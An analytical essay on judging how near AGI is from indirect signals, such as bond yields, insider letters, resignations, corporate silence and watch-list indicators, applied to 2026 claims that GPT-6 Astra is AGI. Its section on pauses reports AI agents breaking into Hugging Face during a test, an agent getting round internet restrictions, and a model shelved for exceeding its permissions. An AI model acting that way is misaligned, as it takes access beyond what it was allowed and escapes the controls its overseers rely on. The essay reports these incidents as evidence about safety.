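Bonds don't depend on the success of any AI company. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise sharply if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

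The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is consumption growth and *σ* is how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *σ* is 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A risk of extinction works like impatience, so a 5 percent chance of extinction each year adds about 5 percentage points to the real rate.

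Interest rates can rise without investors being certain of AGI, but they rise a lot only if investors are fairly confident. Suppose AGI may arrive in five years and would raise growth to 30 percent for the five years after that. A bond that pays $100 in ten years, adjusted for inflation, is worth $82 today if AGI doesn't come and about $23 if it does. With a 10 percent chance of AGI, the bond is worth about $76, and its yield rises from 2 percent to 2.8. With a 50 percent chance, the yield is 6.6 percent. On this model, low real rates are strong evidence that investors are not mostly convinced, but they can't rule out that investors see a 10 percent chance, because government borrowing or a change in inflation risk could easily hide a difference of 0.8 percentage points.

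In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. The rule has exceptions, some of which they list in the later paper. Greater uncertainty makes people save more. In one version of the formula, with *σ* at 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in growth lowers the real rate by 2 points. Growth would also do little to discourage saving if AI produced new goods that kept people eager to spend, or if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours.

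In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released major models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and rarely found falls that large. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases when the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

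The fall is puzzling because the Ramsey rule predicts that interest rates rise when AGI comes nearer. On a simple model, the fall implies that the average release made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other possible explanations, including that AI profits go to rich people who put more money into safe bonds, and that faster growth would make government debt safer.

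The result also depends on which models a researcher counts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated the test with 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. Yields fell by about a tenth of a point around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. For all the models together, the change was roughly zero. Forecasts of AGI moved similarly around both kinds of release, so a change in the expected date of AGI can't easily explain the difference.

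Economists don't agree on which way yields should move. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, workers who fear losing their wages and can't buy risky investments save desperately. The safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Maresca's earlier paper, people compete to own a share of AI's future income, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent. The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes him saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

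AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) treats high yields on long-term bonds as a sign that investors expect AI to speed up growth. Andrews and Farboodi treat falling yields as a sign that investors take transformative AI seriously. Both may be right, since the first claim concerns the level of yields and the second concerns how yields respond to news. But an observer can't calculate a likelihood ratio for bond yields without knowing whether the prospect of transformative AI should raise or lower them, so for now they should barely change her estimate.

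### Letters, pauses and resignations

Insiders sometimes act against their own commercial interest, which rules out the desire for money as the simplest explanation. But they can fear what a system might do without believing that AGI is near. Such an act is evidence of how near AGI is only if the system's abilities prompted it and those abilities are broad.

In July 2026 employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. An employee who signs such a letter risks losing a promotion or the trust of colleagues, and the risk is greater when few people sign. People may want a slower pace because they expect AGI soon, or because they think today's systems are already too hard to control. A letter is therefore evidence about how near AGI is only to the extent that its signers describe abilities outsiders have not seen. The number of people who declined to sign, and their reasons, also matter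 because companies attract people who already believe in AGI.

OpenAI lost time against its rivals when it paused training. In August 2026 it said it had stopped one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused most work in which its strongest models used tools. These pauses show that the agents could do damage and the company's controls had failed. But an agent can break into a computer network without being able to do most jobs, so the pauses are mainly evidence about safety. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits or stricter laws.

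OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do. This is evidence about safety, and if anything it counts slightly against AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because employers can't leave a system to work with high autonomy if it keeps exceeding its instructions. OpenAI also gave up less than it seems by shelving the model, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks.

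A company gives up less by calling for everyone to slow down than by pausing on its own. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a collective slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). If all the companies slow down together, none of them loses its place, and the leaders may benefit because newcomers can't catch up. Amodei may well be sincere, but a rival who cared only about market share could have written much the same essay.

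Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before he had earned the right to keep his shares. People also resign because they are tired, disagree with a manager or have a better offer, but few of them give up shares in a company about to go public. His departure is therefore good evidence that he believes the danger is real. It is weaker evidence about timing, because someone could think AI will probably be fatal and still expect that to take twenty years.

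Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows that an insider can be sincere and still overestimate the pace of progress. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later let him keep them. He plainly believed that AGI was close, but measurable progress in 2025 was slower than his group's *AI 2027* scenario had predicted.

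### When the speaker has something to sell

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has declared that AGI has arrived. Several major AI laboratories use Nvidia's chips, so he benefits when people believe AI is very valuable. This interest makes his statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make it false.

Suppose someone in his position would declare AGI in 95 percent of cases where it had arrived and in 80 percent of cases where it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so his declaration raises a 10 percent estimate that AGI has arrived to just under 12 percent. Someone with nothing to gain might declare it in 60 percent of cases where it had arrived and in 10 percent where it hadn't, a ratio of 6, which raises the same estimate to 40 percent. The first speaker's ratio is still above 1, so his declaration shouldn't be treated as evidence against AGI.

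The same interest makes speakers more believable when they admit something that goes against it, so a chip seller who says progress has stalled deserves far more attention than one who says it is accelerating. With the same figures, if the interested speaker denied that AGI had arrived, the ratio would be 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25, and the estimate would fall from 10 percent to under 3 percent.

Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same week that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, which IBTimes Australia credits Tom's Hardware with pointing out. Outsiders checked the proof and it is correct, regardless of the timing. The timing may not have been deliberate, since Alpöge says the work finished on 16 November, four days before he announced it.

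A company's interests can still affect what it chooses to announce. If Claude had worked for the same six weeks on another famous problem and failed, Anthropic would have had little reason to mention it that week. Observers should therefore trust the theorem fully but be more careful about what it implies about Claude's general ability. Legal documents can help, because investors can sue a company for false statements in the documents it uses to sell shares. A false claim about AI is therefore riskier for the company there than in a post on X.

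### What silence can reveal

Physicists published about a hundred papers on nuclear fission in 1939. The next year, American physicists began to hold back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes what followed. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to look through foreign journals. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and he wanted to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and no new fission papers from leading physicists in the field. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

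Flyorov was right, though Stalin's government did not depend on his inference, because Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research months earlier. He had good grounds for it because the field had been busy and open, physicists in several laboratories had stopped publishing on fission at about the same time, and they had no products to protect. The main rival explanation was that they had moved to other war work, as many American physicists had moved to radar. That would have reduced the number of papers on other nuclear subjects too, which a reader of the journals could check.

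Silence from AI companies is much more common. In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse the full model, which was nowhere near AGI. Björkegren recounts that from GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their models' weights and training methods secret. Some observers noticed that this began when the models became worth money. If companies hide their methods nearly every year, whether or not AGI is near, the likelihood ratio of their secrecy is close to 1.

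A closer equivalent to the missing fission papers would be a strong model that a company uses but doesn't sell. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep such models for their own use. One argued that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A company that believed this would turn customers away to free chips for research, and would lose revenue if it was wrong. Outsiders might notice tighter usage limits or higher prices while the company kept buying chips, but a chip shortage would look much the same.

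Outsiders may also see no gap at all. Another participant expected companies to keep a large model private and sell smaller models that had learned from it, so new products would keep appearing while the best system stayed hidden. Other participants thought that leaks and the companies' habit of boasting would make secrecy hard to maintain. Events in 2026 support them so far. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude for his proof and announced it publicly within days, and OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by a model it had not released. Unlike the physicists of 1940, both companies had more to gain from publicity than from secrecy.

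Suppose a leading company goes a year without releasing a new flagship model. Suppose also that such a gap would occur in 40 percent of cases where AGI is near and in 20 percent of other cases, where the cause might be failed training runs, safety problems or lack of money. The gap would then raise an estimate of the chance that AGI is near from 10 percent to about 18 percent. It would be weaker evidence if the company were also losing staff and cancelling chip orders, and stronger evidence if it were hiring and had stopped talking about one kind of result that it used to advertise. Flyorov could name the physicists whose papers were missing, and an observer of AI who can't say whose results are missing, and since when, probably has no evidence.

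## Writing a watch list and applying it to the claim that AGI has arrived

A watch list is a set of indicators that an observer writes down before she needs them. After a launch, an enthusiast can easily decide that the tasks the new system did well were the important ones, and a sceptic can decide the same about the tasks it failed. This is harder to do if they agreed on the test a year earlier.

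### One indicator, written badly and then well

Suppose a labour ministry wants to know when AI can do most of the work that people do at a computer. An official might write down "AI can do office work as well as people", but that wouldn't have settled the question when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Information Age reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, praised the way Astra fills in forms and works through spreadsheets, often faster than any person. But Astra does many other office tasks badly.

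A usable indicator gives the observation, the threshold, who measures it, what it would change and what would count against it.

| Part | Written badly | Written well |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | AI can do office work | One system does 30 computer-based jobs for three months, alongside newly hired people who get the same instructions |
| Threshold | As well as people | Supervisors who don't know who did the work prefer the system's in at least 20 of the 30 jobs, and it costs no more |
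| Who measures it | Not stated | A statistics office draws the jobs, and a university team with no money from AI companies runs the trial |
| What it would change | Not stated | The ministry starts work within a month on plans for large job losses |
| What would count against it | Not stated | The system wins 19 jobs or fewer, or its developer's staff corrected its work |

The statistics office should draw the jobs after the developer has stopped changing the system, so that nobody can train it for those jobs. Each occupation's chance of being drawn should be proportional to its total pay. The 30 jobs will then represent computer work by value, and rare occupations won't count as much as common ones.

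The threshold is 20 because a system could win 15 or 16 jobs by luck. If the system is better than new hires at half of all computer work, it has about a 5 percent chance of winning 20 or more of the 30 jobs. If it is better at three quarters of the work, the chance is about 89 percent. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore about 18. A trial with ten jobs and a threshold of eight would have a similar false alarm rate, but it would fail the stronger system almost half the time. At salaries of $60,000 a year, three months' wages for 30 new hires would cost $450,000, which a ministry can afford.

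The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had already proposed judging machines by the share of people's jobs they could do, and AGI Society includes his "employment test" among the many tests that researchers have suggested for AGI.

### Canaries

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who is sceptical about the dangers of AI, published a list of warning signs in 2020. He called them canaries, after the birds miners took underground because bad air would affect the birds first. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) describes three of them: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and systems that can answer complex questions in conversation. The forum post *new article from oren etzioni* adds AI doctors and gives Winograd schemas as an example of a limited conversation test.

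The best programs had reached about 90 percent on Winograd schemas in 2019, so that warning sign had largely appeared before Etzioni's article was published. He thought a machine that passed the full Turing test would come too late to be a warning. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, the year before Brockman suggested that AGI had arrived. Self-driving taxis now work in some cities. These are real advances, but it is hard to say what they imply about AGI without knowing which other abilities depend on them.

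In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to choose which milestones to watch. Researchers first ask experts about the limits of the methods they use every day, because experts know more about those limits than about the route to AGI. Each limit becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. A canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it, or one that blocks the only route to something important.

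Suppose the experts agree that a machine needs a flexible memory before it can learn a job over several months, keep a long project consistent or revise an old belief, and think that better vision would help with only one of these. Memory would then be the better canary, because it has three arrows leading out of it and vision has one.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on earlier interviews with 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields. Their candidates were flexible memory, the ability to represent ideas separately and recombine them, and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as another person's intentions. They drew the arrows themselves and offered the map only as an illustration. They also used the name high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for an easier target, a machine that only has to match an average adult on the main abilities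 that paid work needs.

A map like this can mislead when engineers work around a bottleneck. OpenAI's memory features raised Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. The features help Astra within one game, but the higher score doesn't show that Astra could learn a job from months of experience. An observer watching for "better memory" would have recorded a success without learning whether the abilities further along the map were any closer.

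### What researchers said would change their minds

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers in August and September 2025 which milestones would show that AI was about to speed up its own development. The subject came up in 22 of the 25 interviews. Coding ability was the most common answer, with eight mentions. Five people wanted to see a system do independent research once, such as training a small language model almost unaided, even if it couldn't do so reliably. Others suggested measured gains in researchers' productivity.

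More than a year later, some of these milestones have been reached, but interpreting them has been harder. A scientist at an AI company was watching for a time horizon of 40 hours and expected it around spring 2027, assuming that the horizon would double every four months. In November 2026, METR reported a horizon of about a working week. It used a new set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the milestone seems to have come early. At about the same time, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year before. The scientist had picked a good indicator of faster AI research, but agents that can finish such tasks are still bad at judging which research is worth doing.

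A professor in China said it would be a milestone if a model wrote 10,000 lines of code and all of them were correct. Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis literally meets that condition, since it runs to 17 million lines and Lean accepted it. But the professor was thinking of ordinary software, such as a new version of PyTorch, the library many researchers use to build AI models. No program can check all of that software the way Lean checks a proof. The condition should have specified the kind of code and who would judge it.

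Another participant wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold gain in informal polls in October 2026, while METR estimated that the company's overall pace had about doubled. The milestone has therefore been met if we go by staff impressions, but not if we go by METR's estimate of the company's progress.

A PhD student gave the most precise answer. The student wanted an AI system to propose a new approach to post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, and to show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters. The student also expected AI to find much more efficient ways to do the earlier training within one or two years. Other laboratories could repeat either result. The student's proposal still needs a rule for deciding how much of the idea came from people, which has been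 hard to establish even for the Riemann proof.

### RAND's tables

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues has two tables of signals. The first rates how robust each signal is. Trends in computing power, capital investment and the general move towards earlier forecasts get a high rating, scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as they grow) get a medium one, and predictions of a particular year get a low one. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict AGI. Even by that measure, "high" seems generous for the move towards earlier forecasts, since forecasters read the same news and use the same models.

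The second table covers five areas to watch: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing power, and abilities that matter for national security. For each, it gives the current state and the disagreement that progress would help settle. For instance, if AI did a growing share of AI research, a sudden acceleration would become more plausible. The table is more useful than a list of achievements, but it has almost no thresholds, so two officials could disagree about whether the same result showed that anything had changed.

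The RAND report, which language models mostly drafted, still contains some errors and inconsistencies. Its second table puts leading models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, but an earlier chapter gives scores of roughly 85 percent for a Google model and 70 percent for an Anthropic one. The report also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about experts' predictions, although they had accepted a correction to it. Its survey figures do match the original.

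The same row of the table lists FrontierMath as a test that models had not mastered. By September 2026, Astra had nearly cleared the test's hardest tier. An indicator tied to a named benchmark may stay useful for only a few months, so a watch list needs a set date for replacing tests that no longer distinguish between systems.

### Should a threshold trigger a response?

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone changed policy much. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people argue about its meaning when a system crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Yet the same report recommends concrete triggers for reconsidering long timelines. The two positions are compatible if crossing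 a threshold forces people to reconsider but doesn't decide what they do next.

The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were divided about "red lines", limits that would trigger a big response from companies or governments. One problem is that more precise limits measure the danger less well. "Dangerous self-improvement" is hard to test for, but a testable substitute such as "90 percent on this benchmark" may have little to do with self-improvement. Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and one thought that fixed limits would look silly in hindsight. Five participants clearly preferred rules that require companies to report what their systems can do.

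The best argument for red lines is that they are, in the words of a former company researcher, "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A committee that decides case by case can always find a reason to wait, especially if its members have money or reputations at stake. Setting a limit in advance makes that harder.

How automatic a response should be depends partly on its cost. If a response costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss exceeds *C* / *L*. A $2 million security review that would prevent the theft of a $200 million model is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 1 percent. It makes sense to order such a review automatically, because a false alarm wastes only $2 million. A halt to sales that costs $10 billion and prevents a $20 billion loss is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is above 50 percent, and one crossed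 threshold will rarely justify that much confidence.

Sarma and colleagues note that governments need years to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance. A ministry that waits for job losses before starting will be late, so the trigger for preparing has to come well before the trigger for spending most of the money.

### Eight indicators

The list below is for checking whether a system does most paid work better than people, which is roughly how OpenAI's charter defines AGI. The ranks are judgements, and 1 means hardest to fake or earliest to appear.

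| Indicator and threshold | Hard to fake | Early | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National output per hour grows at twice its usual rate for two years | 1 | 8 | Not met; effects on company profits and jobs are small |
| A system passes the 30-job trial | 2 | 7 | No result |
| A system proves, in Lean, 5 of 20 open problems that outside mathematicians chose beforehand | 3 | 3 | Major proofs exist, but the companies chose the problems |
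| A system matches the average person on a new test whose makers have no ties to its developer | 4 | 4 | Mixed; Opus 5 improved less on private games than on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Reviewers who don't know the author accept AI research as often as people's | 5 | 6 | Not met; the original authors rejected both papers in one study |
| A system completes month-long tasks 80 percent of the time | 6 | 5 | Not met; about a week at 50 percent |
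| AI alone doubles a company's pace of AI research, as judged by outsiders with inside access | 7 | 2 | Close; perhaps 1.7 times at Anthropic |
| The head of a leading company says that AGI has arrived | 8 | 1 | Met |

The indicators that are hardest to fake mostly appear late. Two years of national growth is hard to fake, but by then a government has lost most of its time to prepare. An executive can announce AGI at any time, whether or not it has arrived. The proofs are hard to fake and can appear early, but mathematics is a small part of paid work, so even 20 proofs out of 20 would not show that a system could manage a warehouse or teach a class.

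The indicators also overlap, because success at long software tasks, at proofs and at speeding up AI research could all come from training on work that a program can check. Together, these three successes count as somewhat more than one piece of evidence, but much less than three. The research reviews and the job trial are valuable because they depend on human judgement and on work that developers can't easily train a model on millions of times.

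### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman told reporters that it was not unreasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era", and that people might look back and decide AGI was created around this time, perhaps with Astra. He went further in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of Nvidia then wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society observes that neither named a definition, test or threshold.

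Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and irrelevant marketing term on a podcast. So OpenAI's leaders were announcing the AGI era while doubting that the term meant much. OpenAI has also used two definitions of AGI, the one in its charter and "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years and found good evidence for several abilities those tests are meant to measure. Besides the results on games and mathematics, OpenAI reported 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam. These percentages alone don't show whether Astra is better or worse than people, who would also make mistakes on such tests.

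The society could cite only earlier GPT models for some of the older tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. It also distinguished Astra from the stronger internal model that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Astra formalized the proof and checked it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on Astra's own abilities.

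The society's comparison includes ten tasks proposed by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They agreed that completing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of a system's generality, and they set that number in advance, as a watch list should. One task is to turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Astra's work on Navier–Stokes counts in its favour. Another is to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize with little human help, though people could still disagree about whether a book meets that standard. Marcus cited these criteria when he disputed Huang's statement.

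### The critics

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, and one such task would show that Astra doesn't match every human ability. But Astra could still meet the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter, which covers only "most" valuable work.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions of AGI. Whether work is economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society rewards, and "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans or at what. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to call the claim unproven, but it would apply equally to every future system, however capable. Her objection is much weaker once someone picks a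 definition with a clear threshold.

The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel has used Astra in his own work. He told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system that did everything Goertzel does, and faster, would be a strong candidate for AGI under the charter. But he was describing only the tasks he chose for Astra, and he judged the results himself.

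Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another complaint, from independent researchers and benchmark makers who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. This may partly explain some scores that OpenAI measured itself. It is less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, because Astra scored twice as high as Opus 5 when ARC Prize tested both with the same minimal software.

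No institution has the authority to rule on whether a system is AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, because the terms of their partnership depended on such a declaration. Brockman offered a personal opinion, not a declaration of that kind. ARC Prize has said it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. On 8 October, Live Science was still reporting the start of an AGI era as OpenAI's claim.

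### The argument that AGI came before Astra

Some supporters of the claim think Brockman and Huang were late to make it. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed seven months before Astra's release. The article is a commentary by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and reports no new experiments. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

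Chen and colleagues point out that people judge one another's intelligence from what others say and do, and they want machines judged the same way. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises the three levels of evidence they use. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two. They don't require the third, because few people reach it and nobody concludes that the rest lack general intelligence.

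This argument works well against critics who keep demanding more of machines than of people, since almost nobody could pass every test that sceptics have set for AI. It is weaker where it assumes that the same evidence means the same thing for a person and a machine. If a stranger wins a gold medal in mathematics, we can safely assume that she can also remember last week and learn the layout of a new office, because nearly all people can. We can infer much less from a machine's medal, because AI systems are built differently and can be excellent at one thing and hopeless at another. An examiner therefore has to test a machine for those other abilities directly.

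Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI even earlier, to the first large language models. He told Musser that language may be "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains the means to do almost anything else. To predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn a lot about the world, and people can then ask it an unlimited range of questions. In humans, language is more separate from other abilities, and some people who lose it after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. His view explains why chatbots can do so many more kinds of task than chess programs. But a system can attempt every task and still do many of them badly, so breadth alone doesn't meet a definition of AGI that requires performing as well as people.

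### The verdict under each definition

The probabilities below are rough judgements about Astra as OpenAI released it.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' first two levels | Yes, as earlier models did | About 90 percent |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Uncertain | About 50 percent |
| OpenAI's charter, counting only computer work | Probably not | About 10 percent |
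| OpenAI's charter, counting all paid work | No | Under 3 percent |
| Full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | No | Under 3 percent |
| ARC Prize: learns every skill as efficiently as people | No | Under 1 percent |
| HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | No | Close to zero |

Competent AGI is the hardest case to judge. Astra is far above the median skilled adult in mathematics and much programming, and it learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games with fewer moves than the human baseline. But nobody has tested it directly on most cognitive tasks, and learning within a game is different from learning over a month. An observer who cares more about learning than about the number of tasks should put the probability that Competent AGI has arrived below 50 percent.

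Whether a system qualifies as AGI under OpenAI's charter depends largely on whether physical work counts. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do entirely from home accounted for 46 percent of American wages. A system that did all of those jobs and nothing else would fall short of "most" paid work. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, so counting it is the more natural reading.

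Astra probably falls short even on the generous reading. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them, and 35 percent of the longer ones. Research is harder than most office work, so the agents might do better in an ordinary job. But the charter also requires high autonomy, and an employee who failed more than half of such tasks would need close supervision.

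The verdicts on the last four rows are much safer. Hendrycks and colleagues require long-term memory storage for full marks, and a condensed record of one game is the sort of workaround they don't accept. HLMI includes physical tasks such as plumbing and nursing, which a model that only controls a computer can't do.

The most useful missing observation is the result of the 30-job trial. An observer would learn little from another high benchmark score, because she already knows that Astra does very well on some tests. The trial would show whether it can learn an unfamiliar job, keep working for months without rescue, and do this across occupations that its developer did not choose. With a starting estimate of 10 percent for the generous reading of the charter and a likelihood ratio of 18, a pass would raise the estimate to about 67 percent. A failure would lower it to just over 1 percent.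 A pass would also make Competent AGI very likely, but it would barely change the estimate for HLMI, since none of the 30 jobs involves physical work. Neither result would give Chen and colleagues a reason to change their minds.
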